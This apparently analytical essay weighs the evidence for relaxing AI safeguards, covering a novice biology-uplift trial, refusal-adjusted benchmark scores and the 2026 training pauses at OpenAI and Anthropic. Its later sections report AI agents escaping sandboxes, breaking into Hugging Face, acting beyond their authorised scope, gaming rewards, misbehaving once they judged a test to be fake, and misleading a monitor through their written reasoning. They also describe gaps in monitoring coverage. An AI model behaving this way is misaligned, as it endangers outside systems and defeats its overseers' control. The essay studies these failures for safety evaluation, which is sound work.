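But Anthropic did not say what result would support such a conclusion. Since October 2024, its policy had been to ask for an overall argument that a model was far enough from the threshold, because fixed tests might miss new dangers or be too strict. That allows for better evidence as testing improves, but it also means a precaution can last indefinitely because nobody has said what would end it.

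### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The most direct public evidence on uplift comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Between June and August 2025, they gave 153 people with little laboratory experience access to a working laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. They randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and ran without safety classifiers. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

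The main outcome was completing three core tasks, which four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did. The AI group did better on other measures. In cell growing, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. The team also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

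Because so few people finished, the team later pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. The model estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than a planned one, although several versions of the model produced similar estimates.

The trial was too small to compare the two groups reliably, because so few participants completed the core tasks. The researchers had assumed when planning it that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete them. Experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. Either set of rates would have produced dozens of completions, but there were only nine.

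### Why "no significant difference" is not reassurance

A difference is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce one so large. A trial may find no significant difference because there is no important difference or because the trial was too small to detect one. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, their trial would have had about a 36% chance of detecting it. Doubling the odds would have raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

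The result is still some evidence against AI doubling the odds. Given nine completions in all, a split of four to five is about 40% as likely if AI doubles the odds as if it makes no difference. Someone who had thought the two possibilities equally likely should now put the probability of a doubling at about 30%. That is a meaningful drop from 50%, but few people would remove a safeguard against mass death because of it.

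Equivalence testing is designed for cases like this. Before seeing any data, the evaluator chooses the largest tolerable uplift. After the trial, the evaluator calculates an interval for the uplift and compares it with that limit. If the whole interval is below the limit, the trial has shown that the uplift is tolerable. If the whole interval is above the limit, the uplift is too large. If the limit falls inside the interval, the trial is inconclusive. A full equivalence test also sets a lower limit, but only the upper one matters for a safety decision.

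The table applies three possible limits to the trial. A limit of 2 means that AI may at most double a novice's chance of success.

| Outcome | Success with AI relative to internet alone | 95% interval | Below 1.5? | Below 2? | Below 3? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 | Not shown | Not shown | Shown |
| A typical task, pooled estimate | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 | Not shown | Not shown | Shown |
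| Growing cells | 1.25 | about 0.97 to 1.6 | Not shown | Shown | Shown |

The first two intervals end at the same number by coincidence. The interval for growing cells, a standard approximation from the published success rates, is much narrower because more than half the participants succeeded at that task. But growing cells is only one step, and a person who can do it may be far from completing the rest.

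The trial's interval ends at 2.62, so by the table it shows an uplift below 3. But nobody chose 3 as the limit in advance, and choosing it after seeing the interval would defeat the purpose of the method. The researchers designed the trial to detect a benefit from AI, not to rule one out.

The limit should be based on the harm the uplift would cause and the benefits the safeguard prevents. Suppose that without AI, novices would cause one attack a century, killing 10,000 people. If AI doubled their success, it would add 100 expected deaths a year, and if it raised their success by a fifth, it would add 20. These figures are invented and the real ones are extremely uncertain, but anyone who picks a limit of 2 or 1.2 is implicitly making an assumption like this. The companies' thresholds contain no such number. OpenAI's refers to "meaningful" help, and Anthropic's to models that "significantly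 help" people with basic technical backgrounds. Hong and colleagues note that there is no consensus on how much uplift for novices matters.

A stricter limit also needs a much larger trial. Suppose AI truly made no difference and 6.6% of each group completed the core tasks. To have an 80% chance of getting the whole 95% interval below 2, a trial would need about 460 people in each group, six times as many as this one. A limit of 1.5 would require about 1,350 in each group. A longer trial, or one with easier tasks, would need fewer people because a larger share of them would succeed.

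### Newer models than the trial's

The trial is also old for this field. Participants got access to GPT-5 only about two weeks before the trial ended, and to Claude Opus 4.1 in the last week. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst case from the most capable models.

It is hard to say how much a newer model would change the result. In one of the core tasks, the models often recommended the wrong materials, and better models would presumably make fewer such mistakes. But both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model, probably because hands-on skills are easier to learn by watching someone. People may also have become better at using AI since the trial, in which 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to analyse.

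One response is to leave a margin for progress by requiring uplift to be well below the tolerable limit, so that the conclusion still holds for the next model. Anthropic's early policy had such a buffer for its capability tests. In 2024 the company replaced it with a general requirement to estimate future progress, saying the science was not mature enough for a precise buffer. Even a margin that nobody can calculate is better than none, but it makes an already demanding trial harder to pass.

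Evidence since 2025 has increasingly supported keeping the safeguards. OpenAI extended the precautionary High classification to the reasoning version of GPT-5 in August 2025. For GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a later model for biology and drug research, OpenAI reported test results that met the threshold for High but fell short of the next level, Critical. A model reaches Critical if it can, for example, enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. These results mean that if OpenAI had dropped its safeguards, it would soon have had to rebuild them. Anthropic gave a similar reason for acting early, saying it wanted to develop and refine its protections before it needed them. The later OpenAI results do not show that the caution about ChatGPT agent in July 2025 was correct, because they concern stronger models.

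### Testing models with safeguards on and off

A model scores no points for a question it refuses to answer, even if it knows the answer. A low score from a model with its safeguards on may therefore mean that the model knows little, or that it knows a great deal and refuses to share it. Sri Lanka's count of 17 malaria cases was ambiguous in the same way, because it could have meant that the threat of malaria had passed or that control measures were suppressing it.

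OpenAI's latest biology model shows unusually clearly how much refusals can lower a model's test score. GPT-Rosalind-6, released on 30 October 2026, has the same weights (the numbers that determine a model's behavior) as the company's main model, GPT-6 Astra. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that OpenAI did no extra training and changed only what the model will answer and who may use it. On a test of biological-risk knowledge, Astra refused 29.2% of the questions and scored 63.3%, while GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% and scored 78.3%. Anyone who had tested only Astra would have underestimated what the weights can do by at least 15 points.

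GPT-Rosalind-6 still refuses some questions, so OpenAI also calculated its score with every refusal counted as correct, and got 85.0%. Without refusals, the model should score between roughly 78.3% and 85.0%. OpenAI treats 80% on this test as a sign of High capability, and the model would reach that by correctly answering about a quarter of the questions it refused. It probably would, since it answered most of the other questions correctly. With refusals counted as correct, the model passed the High mark on three of four tests, and OpenAI kept the High classification.

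The adjustment is deliberately pessimistic, and the trial with novices showed that a knowledge-test score does not measure uplift. But the adjusted score is still better than one that refusals have lowered by an unknown amount, because it errs in a known direction.

Developers also need to test with the safeguards on, to see whether they work. In the ChatGPT agent system card, OpenAI reported tests of each layer of safeguards. Specialists with biosafety-related doctorates wrote prompts meant to make the model give dangerous help, and the model answered 87.9% of them safely with its training as the only safeguard. The first classifier caught 96% of biology-related content and passed it to a second, which caught 83.8% of the dangerous content in a difficult test.

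If the layers failed independently, about 2.4% of the specialists' prompts would get a dangerous answer past all of them. Without the classifiers, the figure would be 12.1%. This comparison shows only roughly how much removing the classifiers would increase the risk, because a trick that works on the model may also work on the classifiers, and because OpenAI filled the second classifier's test with cases that an earlier version had gotten wrong.

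A rate of 2.4% is also less reassuring when an attacker can keep trying. At that rate, a person who made 100 independent attempts would have a 91% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI expects that an attacker would need to question the model persistently for weeks or months, so it also scans conversations for suspicious accounts and bans them. Longer attacks give the company more chances to notice.

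A test can miss a dangerous capability even when the model's refusals have been removed. OpenAI describes its capability results as a lower bound, since better prompts or tools might reveal more capability. Its Preparedness Framework also covers sandbagging, in which a model performs differently in a test than it would in real use. In that case, the framework calls for a test method that overcomes the problem or a cautious upper estimate of what the model can do.

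Comparisons also need matching conditions. On the day it released GPT-Rosalind-6, OpenAI lowered one of Astra's biology scores from 61.6% to 59.2% because SecureBio had given Astra web search, which the comparison models lacked. The error was small and made Astra look slightly more dangerous than it was. A similar error that understated the danger could matter a good deal for a model near a threshold.

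### Researchers whom the filters block

The main argument for relaxing these safeguards is that they obstruct people who study diseases. OpenAI set its classifiers to catch as much dangerous content as possible and acknowledged that they would sometimes block safe uses. In the difficult test, about 35% of the content the second classifier flagged was acceptable. The share in everyday use could be higher, because dangerous requests are much rarer there, or lower, because ordinary questions are easier to recognise as harmless. Anthropic likewise said that its classifiers might occasionally block legitimate questions.

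Better classifiers can reduce these mistakes, but part of the burden comes from deliberate policy. OpenAI's category of high-risk "dual use" biology includes help that could serve vaccine or drug research as well as weapons, and the company trained ChatGPT agent never to give detailed, practical help of this kind. The agent is working as OpenAI intended when it refuses such help to a vaccine researcher, so a more accurate filter would refuse that researcher more reliably.

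Safeguards that block scientists may do considerable harm. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-Rosalind-6 succeeded 61.3% of the time on tasks supplied by working scientists, up from 44.0% for the previous version. If models like this can speed up vaccine development, a filter that stops researchers from using them could also lead to deaths, though nobody has published a good estimate of how many.

A company can keep a safeguard but burden fewer students and researchers by making its filters narrower. Anthropic aimed its ASL-3 measures at extended help with the whole process of making a weapon, not at single facts that anyone can look up. Someone could still combine answers that each look harmless into something dangerous, which is one reason to monitor accounts as well as individual replies.

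Vetted access helps researchers whom even an accurate filter blocks, because it depends on who is asking. According to a log published by Anthropic (2026), the company planned in October 2024 to judge potential partners by their trustworthiness and the benefits of their work, and the vetting would make up for the weaker filters. Anthropic confirmed in a later summary of its safeguards that some users have access without the classifiers' restrictions.

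OpenAI makes GPT-Rosalind-6 available only to approved organisations, which must show a legitimate purpose in the life sciences, a credible use and proper control over who can log in. Qualified staff must review the model's results before these inform experiments or other important decisions. The model still refuses to help make biological weapons. It is more capable than its predecessor and somewhat stricter. The predecessor refused only 1.8% of the questions in the biological-risk test.

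This arrangement excludes independent researchers and small groups that cannot meet the administrative requirements. It also depends on nobody stealing a login or misusing a legitimate one. The absence of misuse by approved customers is weak evidence that a public release would be safe, because the vetting is supposed to keep out the people most likely to misuse the model.

Approved customers could, however, help a company measure how much legitimate work its public filter obstructs. With their consent, the company could run the filter on their conversations without letting it block anything, and record what it would have blocked. It would also learn the topics on which it could safely narrow the filter first, without reducing anyone's protection in the process.

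### Lowering safeguards because of evidence or competition

A company can justify weaker safeguards by showing that its model is less dangerous than it feared. It can also argue that the model may be dangerous but its own safeguards no longer prevent much harm, because a competitor offers an equally capable model without them. The companies' written rules treat these arguments very differently.

Anthropic has become stricter about the evidence for relaxing safeguards. In 2025 it said that it might remove the ASL-3 protections from Opus 4. Under the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) effective from July, the company will "maintain or improve" those protections for models that could significantly help novices. It may change the details if the protections as a whole remain at least as robust, which leaves room for narrower filters and vetted access. It must report noteworthy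 changes and try to ensure that lasting ones do not significantly increase the risk. Anthropic's board can change the policy, but the company must publish the changes by the day they take effect.

Anthropic has become more permissive in how its policy treats competition. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the original policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next danger level. Under the February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic firmly commits to delay only if it has a significant lead in highly capable models, or if all its rivals have strong safeguards and its own do not yet match them. The company argues that if it paused alone, less careful developers would set the pace.

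This change mainly affects whether Anthropic goes ahead with more powerful models. The company says it expects to carry out its own plans, including the ASL-3 protections, whatever its competitors do. If an argument based on competitors' risks plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report. The company must also disclose how its safeguards compare with its competitors' and acknowledge if the absolute risk is high.

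OpenAI's rule applies more directly to existing safeguards. In April 2025, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable protection. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and assess that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework contains a looser condition, under which the company's adoption of its protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

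The argument from competition has some merit. Suppose 100 people would misuse a model and a filter stops 90 of them. If a rival releases an equally good model without a filter, and 72 of those 90 people switch to it, the first company's filter prevents only 18 misuses. It still blocks as many legitimate researchers, so a filter that was clearly worthwhile may no longer be.

But those 18 misuses could be very serious, and the calculation assumes that the rival's model is just as capable and just as easy to obtain. A company with a commercial interest in the answer would have to judge whether both assumptions hold. It would also have to show that the adjustment does not "meaningfully" increase the overall risk. Without a number for the largest tolerable increase, this condition has the same weakness as the companies' thresholds for uplift.

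This kind of relaxation is also hard to reverse. Once both companies have removed their filters, neither achieves much by restoring its own, because most of the people it stops can use the other's model. Either company acting alone would prevent 18 misuses, while both together could prevent 90. A company that relaxes because of a rival could reduce this problem by committing in advance to restore its safeguards as soon as the rival adds some.

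OpenAI's clause may not last, because the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework in August 2026, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, the company now evaluates both models and safeguards at each stage from training to public release, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage.

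## Restarting AI training after the safety pauses of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI paused much of its training afterwards and paused again in September when another model reached the internet. Anthropic also stopped some training and testing that summer after finding that its Claude models had broken into real systems during tests.

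A pause in training is a nearly perfect safeguard while it lasts, because a model that isn't running can't attack anything. But it also stops most of a developer's work, including much of its safety research. Both companies therefore replaced their pauses with weaker safeguards: sandboxes (isolated computing environments), monitors that watch what models do, and training that makes models less inclined to break rules. The decision to restart depended on how well these safeguards would work, and weeks without an incident during a pause could not show that.

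### OpenAI's restarts from July to October

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. Employees had limited, monitored access to it, and it misbehaved in ways that OpenAI's tests had not predicted. In one case it got around the restrictions on outside access and posted its work on a public site, although it had been told to report only internally. OpenAI paused access, trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can stop it. It then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. OpenAI restored limited access, and by 20 July the model had been in use again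 for several weeks without a serious failure.

Another restart had already gone wrong. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents in training had been exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission since May. In early July their activity knocked out an internal service. The security team closed a known weakness, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service. OpenAI then resumed its cybersecurity evaluations. By 8 July agents had found a new way onto the internet, and by 11 July they were inside Hugging Face's systems. An OpenAI team had noticed some of the forbidden activity in late May, but the people who led the July repairs did not realise what it meant.

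After the break-in, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet-capable tools in its research clusters, then let individual projects resume under new controls. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks and training rewards its successes, on the latest models it intended to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced this on 18 August. The largest planned RL run was still on hold, as was much of the work on Astra, a forthcoming model that OpenAI suspected had critical cyberattack abilities. Forkast quotes Mia Glaese, who leads safety and alignment at OpenAI: "We are very far from everything running back to normal."

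OpenAI said it wanted more evidence of alignment before it went ahead with the largest run, but did not say how much. On 26 August it still described the run as on hold, and on 28 August it restarted it. OpenAI explained in *Path to Astra* (2026) on 1 September that new safety and security requirements were in place. Some smaller experimental runs remained on hold.

OpenAI halted training of its most capable models in September after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. NDTV dates the incident to 2 September. But The Tribune quotes OpenAI as saying that training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, which puts the start of the pause on 20 September. NDTV's date is probably a mistake for 20 September, since otherwise OpenAI would have waited 18 days before pausing. OpenAI publicly explained the restart on 23 October.

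| What restarted | Evidence or changes OpenAI cited | What stayed restricted | Outside check of the restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-horizon model, before 20 July | Replay of past failures, retraining, session monitor | Limited, monitored access | None mentioned |
| Cybersecurity evaluations, early July | Known weakness closed, service rebuilt | No permitted internet access | None mentioned |
| RL on models for release, after two weeks | Stronger isolation, attack tests, wider monitoring | Largest run and many Astra projects | None mentioned |
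| Largest RL run, 28 August | New safety and security requirements | Some smaller experimental runs | None mentioned |
| RL and internal use of frontier models, 1 October | Attack tests by AI agents, repairs, better monitoring and shutdown systems | No internet access | Review of an older monitoring system, fixes not verified |

No source attributes the September incident to the August restart, and the research model involved may have been unrelated to the largest run. The incident is still evidence about the new requirements. OpenAI considered them good enough to restart its largest run, and about three weeks later a configuration error let a model onto the internet.

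### Tests built from the last failure

Much of the evidence for these restarts came from replaying past incidents. OpenAI said its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI had improved the monitor using lessons from that incident, so the test shows that the monitor can catch the failure it was tuned to catch. The replay of the long-horizon model has a similar weakness.

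When Anthropic tested monitors on its own incidents, the blocking monitors it had built afterwards caught the behaviour reliably. Monitors it had not built for these failures had mixed results, which are a fairer guide to how well a system copes with surprises. One of them, which screens actions in Anthropic's coding product, would have blocked 66% of the actions in one incident, 55% in another and 7% in a third.

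A developer can get evidence that is less biased in the monitor's favour by tuning the monitor on some incidents and testing it on the rest. OpenAI should have plenty of incidents for this. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that by October the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

### Repaired faults and the ones nobody found

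Before the October restart, OpenAI ran a more demanding test than replaying old failures: it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and badly configured services that let them escape sandboxes, move between systems, communicate across barriers and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses, tightened its network restrictions and resumed training.

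When one search finds many faults in a system, the system probably has others. Each repair still leaves one fewer to worry about, and the findings show that the search was good enough to detect real problems, which a search that finds nothing cannot show by itself. One of the flaws was in a widely used data-compression tool that OpenAI depended on. The tool's developers had fixed the root cause in their source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version.

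Statisticians have a way to estimate what a search has missed. Suppose agents try to escape 1,000 times, and five of the routes they discover turn up only once each. I. J. Good published the following estimate in 1953, crediting the idea to Alan Turing:

chance that the next attempt succeeds by an undiscovered route ≈ routes seen exactly once / attempts

The estimate here is 5/1,000, or 0.5%, and closing all the known routes does not reduce it. If the agents had found every route dozens of times, the estimate would be close to zero, even if there were more faults in total. How often OpenAI's agents found each fault would therefore be more informative than how many faults OpenAI repaired.

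The 0.5% figure could be too low, because an agent that finds an easy way out has no reason to look for a hard one. Once the easy route is closed, it may keep looking, as OpenAI's agents did in July. The figure could also be too high for ordinary training, where nobody tells the models to escape. The best check is to repeat the whole exercise after the repairs. Neither The Straits Times nor The Tribune mentions a repeat or gives the number of attempts.

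OpenAI reported finding no remaining route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. Difficult routes could still exist, as could easy ones on which the monitors would have to catch the agent in time. Agents will also get better at finding difficult routes. Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, called relying on secure test environments alone a "losing battle" in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), because the agents would be much more capable in six months. If she is right, a test in which the agent fails to escape soon goes out of date and has to be repeated for each new model.

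### What the outside reviewers found

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, examined OpenAI's monitoring from 21 July to 11 August and published a summary on 22 October. Each sent one researcher, who had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they found a weakness that could have let agents take hundreds of actions unmonitored. They also found a possible way for coding agents to act with all the permissions of the person using them. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reports the researchers' estimate that only 75–94% of the internal agent traffic from OpenAI's stronger models was eligible for monitoring.

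These findings matter for the October decision because OpenAI was relying on monitors to catch whatever got past the sandboxes. But the findings may be out of date, because the reviewers assessed the system as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding it while they worked. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this when they published, three weeks after training resumed.

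Two separate searches can also help estimate the number of undiscovered faults, if both cover the same system:

total faults ≈ (faults found by A × faults found by B) / faults found by both

Suppose OpenAI finds 20 faults and an outside team finds 15. If both teams found five of the same faults, the estimate is 60 faults in total, of which 30 are undiscovered. If they found 12 of the same faults, the estimate is 25, of which two are undiscovered. Ecologists use this method to count fish, by marking and releasing one catch and then counting the marked fish in the next. It tends to underestimate software faults because both teams find the easy ones and miss the hard ones.

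The published findings do not support such a calculation. METR and Redwood mainly studied monitoring, while OpenAI's search concentrated on ways out of the sandboxes, and neither side has published a full list of the faults it found. OpenAI received a 61-page report and had the right to redact sensitive information from the public summary. It could still let an outside team attack the repaired system without seeing OpenAI's list of faults, and then publish only the three counts, which would reveal very little to an attacker.

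### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It can bias a result, because a model that behaves well only when it notices a test will look safer than it is. Suppose a model would do something harmful in 1% of real tasks, but recognises 90% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. Testers will measure a rate of about 0.1%. Running 100 times as many tests will reduce the random error in that estimate but not the bias.

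OpenAI's most impressive result about Astra is open to this doubt. OpenAI gave models the hardest tasks from the evaluation behind the Hugging Face incident and added bait, in the form of security infrastructure that a model might attack instead of solving its task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, took the bait in 56% of tests when its production safeguards were off, while Astra never did. At Astra's launch, OpenAI reported rates of 48% for Sol and 0% for Astra on what seems to be a closely related test.

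Such a large difference cannot be chance unless there were very few tests, but *Path to Astra* does not give the number of tests or say how often Astra recognised the bait. Suppose every acceptable model would leave the bait alone, and so would 30% of dangerous ones because they can always spot this kind of trap. The likelihood ratio of a clean result then can't fall below 0.3, even after a million tests. Starting from even odds, the probability of danger would still be about 23%. The 30% is hypothetical, and nothing OpenAI has published shows that Astra was pretending. For stronger evidence, testers need bait that a model cannot distinguish from a real opportunity, or a way to check whether the model recognised the bait.

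Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. Anthropic's September 2026 study of its incidents has the most detailed measurements of this. An automated auditor recreated the conditions of the worst incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded malicious software to a public repository. The auditor gave the model a hacking exercise with no permitted solution and tried to draw out bad behaviour. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models.

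In every harmful run, the model concluded in its written reasoning that something about the situation was fake. In 76% of the harmful Mythos 5 runs, it treated the whole environment as simulated. In the rest, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but decided that the people it dealt with were bots or actors. The situation was in fact simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the rates to real life.

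For example, if a model concludes that 60% of test environments are fake and misbehaves in half of those, its measured rate of misbehavior is 30%. If it reaches that conclusion in only 2% of real environments, and again misbehaves in half of those, its real rate is 1%. A company that relied on the 30% figure might prolong a pause unnecessarily. More runs would not help here either. Going from 150 runs to 1,000 would reduce the margin of error around a measured rate of 31% from about 7 percentage points to 3, but it would not show how often the model mistakes reality for a test.

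The original incidents suggest that this mistake is too common to ignore. Claude's instructions had falsely described its environment as a simulation without internet access. Mythos 5 kept calling the environment simulated despite strong evidence that it was real. Anthropic restarted the model from various points in the transcript, editing the evidence to make it clearer that the environment was real. This did little to change the model's actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. It was also more likely to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers. Another model stopped its attack as soon as it realised that the target was real, but it continued in most reruns, so it may have stopped the first time by chance.

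The same reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's monitors. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, apparently because it accepted the model's written reasoning that nothing was real. When Anthropic showed the monitor only the actions and results, it flagged about 50%.

### Anthropic's selective restart

Anthropic restarted in smaller steps than OpenAI did. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), the company had paused its higher-risk RL environments, the sets of tasks on which models train, for several weeks. It built a program that detects attempts to probe or escape the environment. Most RL then resumed, but some high-risk environments stayed paused until someone could review them by hand, and others until the detector was improved. Internal cybersecurity evaluations resumed after Anthropic moved the high-risk ones to stronger sandboxes.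 Outside testers could resume theirs if they followed new rules on isolation, scope and live monitoring.

Approving each training environment separately resembles the FAA's separate approvals for each airline. Anthropic could resume most of its training without waiting for the hardest cases, and it could stop one environment without stopping the rest. The comparison is imperfect because a model carries what it learns in one environment into all the others, whereas a badly run airline does not make other airlines' engines less reliable.

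Anthropic showed this by deliberately training a model on 80 real environments in which models could cheat or had already cheated. The model became willing to attack simulated outside systems to get high scores. In a simplified version of the Hugging Face incident, it attacked in 38% of runs, with a 95% interval of roughly 26% to 52%, while eight production models never attacked. As Kaur pointed out, laboratories rarely publish how their tests perform on a model they know to be dangerous, but here Anthropic did. A model this dangerous would get through ten runs without an attack less than 1% of the time, so ten clean runs would have a likelihood ratio of about 0.008 for such a model. They would be much weaker evidence against a model having a different fault or a lower rate of attack.

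A few bad environments can affect the whole model, so the quality of the review matters a great deal. Anthropic had already frozen changes to its production environments for about a month in April and flagged more than 10% of them for problems. It readmitted those only after repairs and required a new certificate for each. Even so, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. In response, Anthropic made warnings harder to dismiss, which will presumably also keep more harmless environments out of use.

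Anthropic had also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and set criteria that each team had to meet before returning to its previous work. Most teams had met them by early summer. The criteria were a real test of readiness, but Anthropic acknowledged that the effort had not covered evaluations, especially those run by outside partners, which is where the incidents reported in July took place.

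### A regression within the noise

An earlier Anthropic decision is an especially clear case of relaxing a safeguard because of a noisy test. While training Mythos 5, the company had early versions of a few environments that teach a model to respect limits, for example by rewarding it for giving up when a task is impossible. The team suspected that these environments made the model lazy, so it trained one version of the model with them and one without.

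The version without the environments did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the variation Anthropic had seen between training runs. Employees found it much more usable, so Anthropic released it. Anthropic is now reasonably confident that removing the environments was a mistake, and says it probably contributed to Mythos 5 being unusually misaligned.

Anthropic had good evidence that employees preferred one version and weak evidence that this version was less safe. It made the easy mistake of choosing the option with the clearer benefit. As in the laboratory trial with novices, finding no clear difference did not rule out a harmful one. An equivalence test would have been a better guide.

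In a later experiment, Anthropic gave a partly trained version of Mythos 5 a wider range of such environments. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more severe self-serving reasoning, this version averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model. The difference is only a rough measure of how much removing the original environments raised the released model's score, because the new set was larger and probably better.

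### A model that OpenAI shelved

In late September 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

This is some evidence that OpenAI's tests can stop a release, even one with a great deal of money behind it. It also shows that a clean result on one model is weak evidence about the next. Astra had gone beyond its authorised scope in 0% of OpenAI's tests, but a successor with nearly the same name did not reliably do as well. Tests before a training restart have a similar limit, because the training then changes the model that was tested. Testing during the run is therefore at least as important as testing before it. In February, Anthropic noticed that another model had begun to game its rewards during training, so it discarded three days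 of training and resumed from an earlier copy.

Without the number of tests or the failure rate, outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI was right to hold GPT-6.1 Astra back. The tests could have made the model look more dangerous than it is if it broke rules mainly when it thought the situation was not real. OpenAI would know better, and it probably did not make the decision lightly, since holding the model back went against its commercial interest.

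### The costs of staying paused

Developers have good reasons to keep pauses short. OpenAI said the new controls had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. Monitoring alone adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. A pause in internal use of the models also affects almost everyone at the company. OpenAI said that by mid-August its median researcher, ranked by use of agents, was using more than $600 worth of AI computing a day.

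Some of that research is about safety. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models, and AI agents found the weaknesses it repaired before October. Some of those weaknesses would have gone undiscovered if capable models had stayed switched off. OpenAI reduced this problem in August by moving safety and alignment projects to the new secure environments first.

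New models may also be safer than the ones they replace. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on OpenAI's tests, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did better than Mythos 5 on Anthropic's. If those results hold up in real use, a long pause keeps people using the less reliable models. But this argument depends on the results being sound, which is the point in dispute, and newer models are not always better behaved, as GPT-6.1 Astra showed.

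The useful comparison is between restarting now and restarting slightly later. Suppose two more weeks of testing and repairs would cut the chance of a serious incident from 5% to 3%. The delay is worthwhile if an incident would be more than 50 times as bad as losing two weeks. Many people would say that a break-in exposing a limited amount of private data is not that bad, but an attack on a hospital network or a power grid easily could be. If the lab only waits and nothing changes, the delay has no value. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, made a similar point in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), arguing that labs need enough time to meet reasonable safety standards rather than a fixed delay.

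On the published evidence, resuming some training on 1 October was defensible. OpenAI had looked hard for weaknesses, repaired what it found and cut off internet access, which makes an escape less likely and limits the damage an escaped agent can do. Resuming all training at once was harder to defend. OpenAI could have restarted its lower-risk runs on 1 October and held back the rest until outsiders had attacked the repaired system. METR and Redwood's review had taken two researchers three weeks, so this might have delayed the remaining runs by about as long. Press accounts of the restart don't mention any such stages.

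### Developers as judges of their own readiness

In each of these restarts the developer set the standard, ran the tests and decided whether it had passed. Each day of delay also hurt the developer. This can affect the outcome even when everyone is honest, because a tired team under pressure can sincerely believe that the last repair was enough. In early July OpenAI's security team had good reason to want the agents contained, but still missed what colleagues had seen in May.

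Preparing material for outside reviewers can uncover problems before the reviewers find any themselves. On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents after scanning about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while gathering material for METR, it found a fourth incident in transcripts that the scan had missed. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. Anthropic had first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but it withdrew that description after a longer analysis pointed to misaligned behaviour. METR's investigation will run for at least eight weeks, with access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. It covers what happened but not whether Anthropic was ready to restart training.

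Outside checks on a developer's evidence have already been proposed and piloted. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* argues that AI companies should have outsiders assess whether they have enough evidence for their claims about risk. Other industries often organise such evidence in a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case for restarting training would have to state what the new safeguards must achieve, and someone other than its author could then look for gaps.

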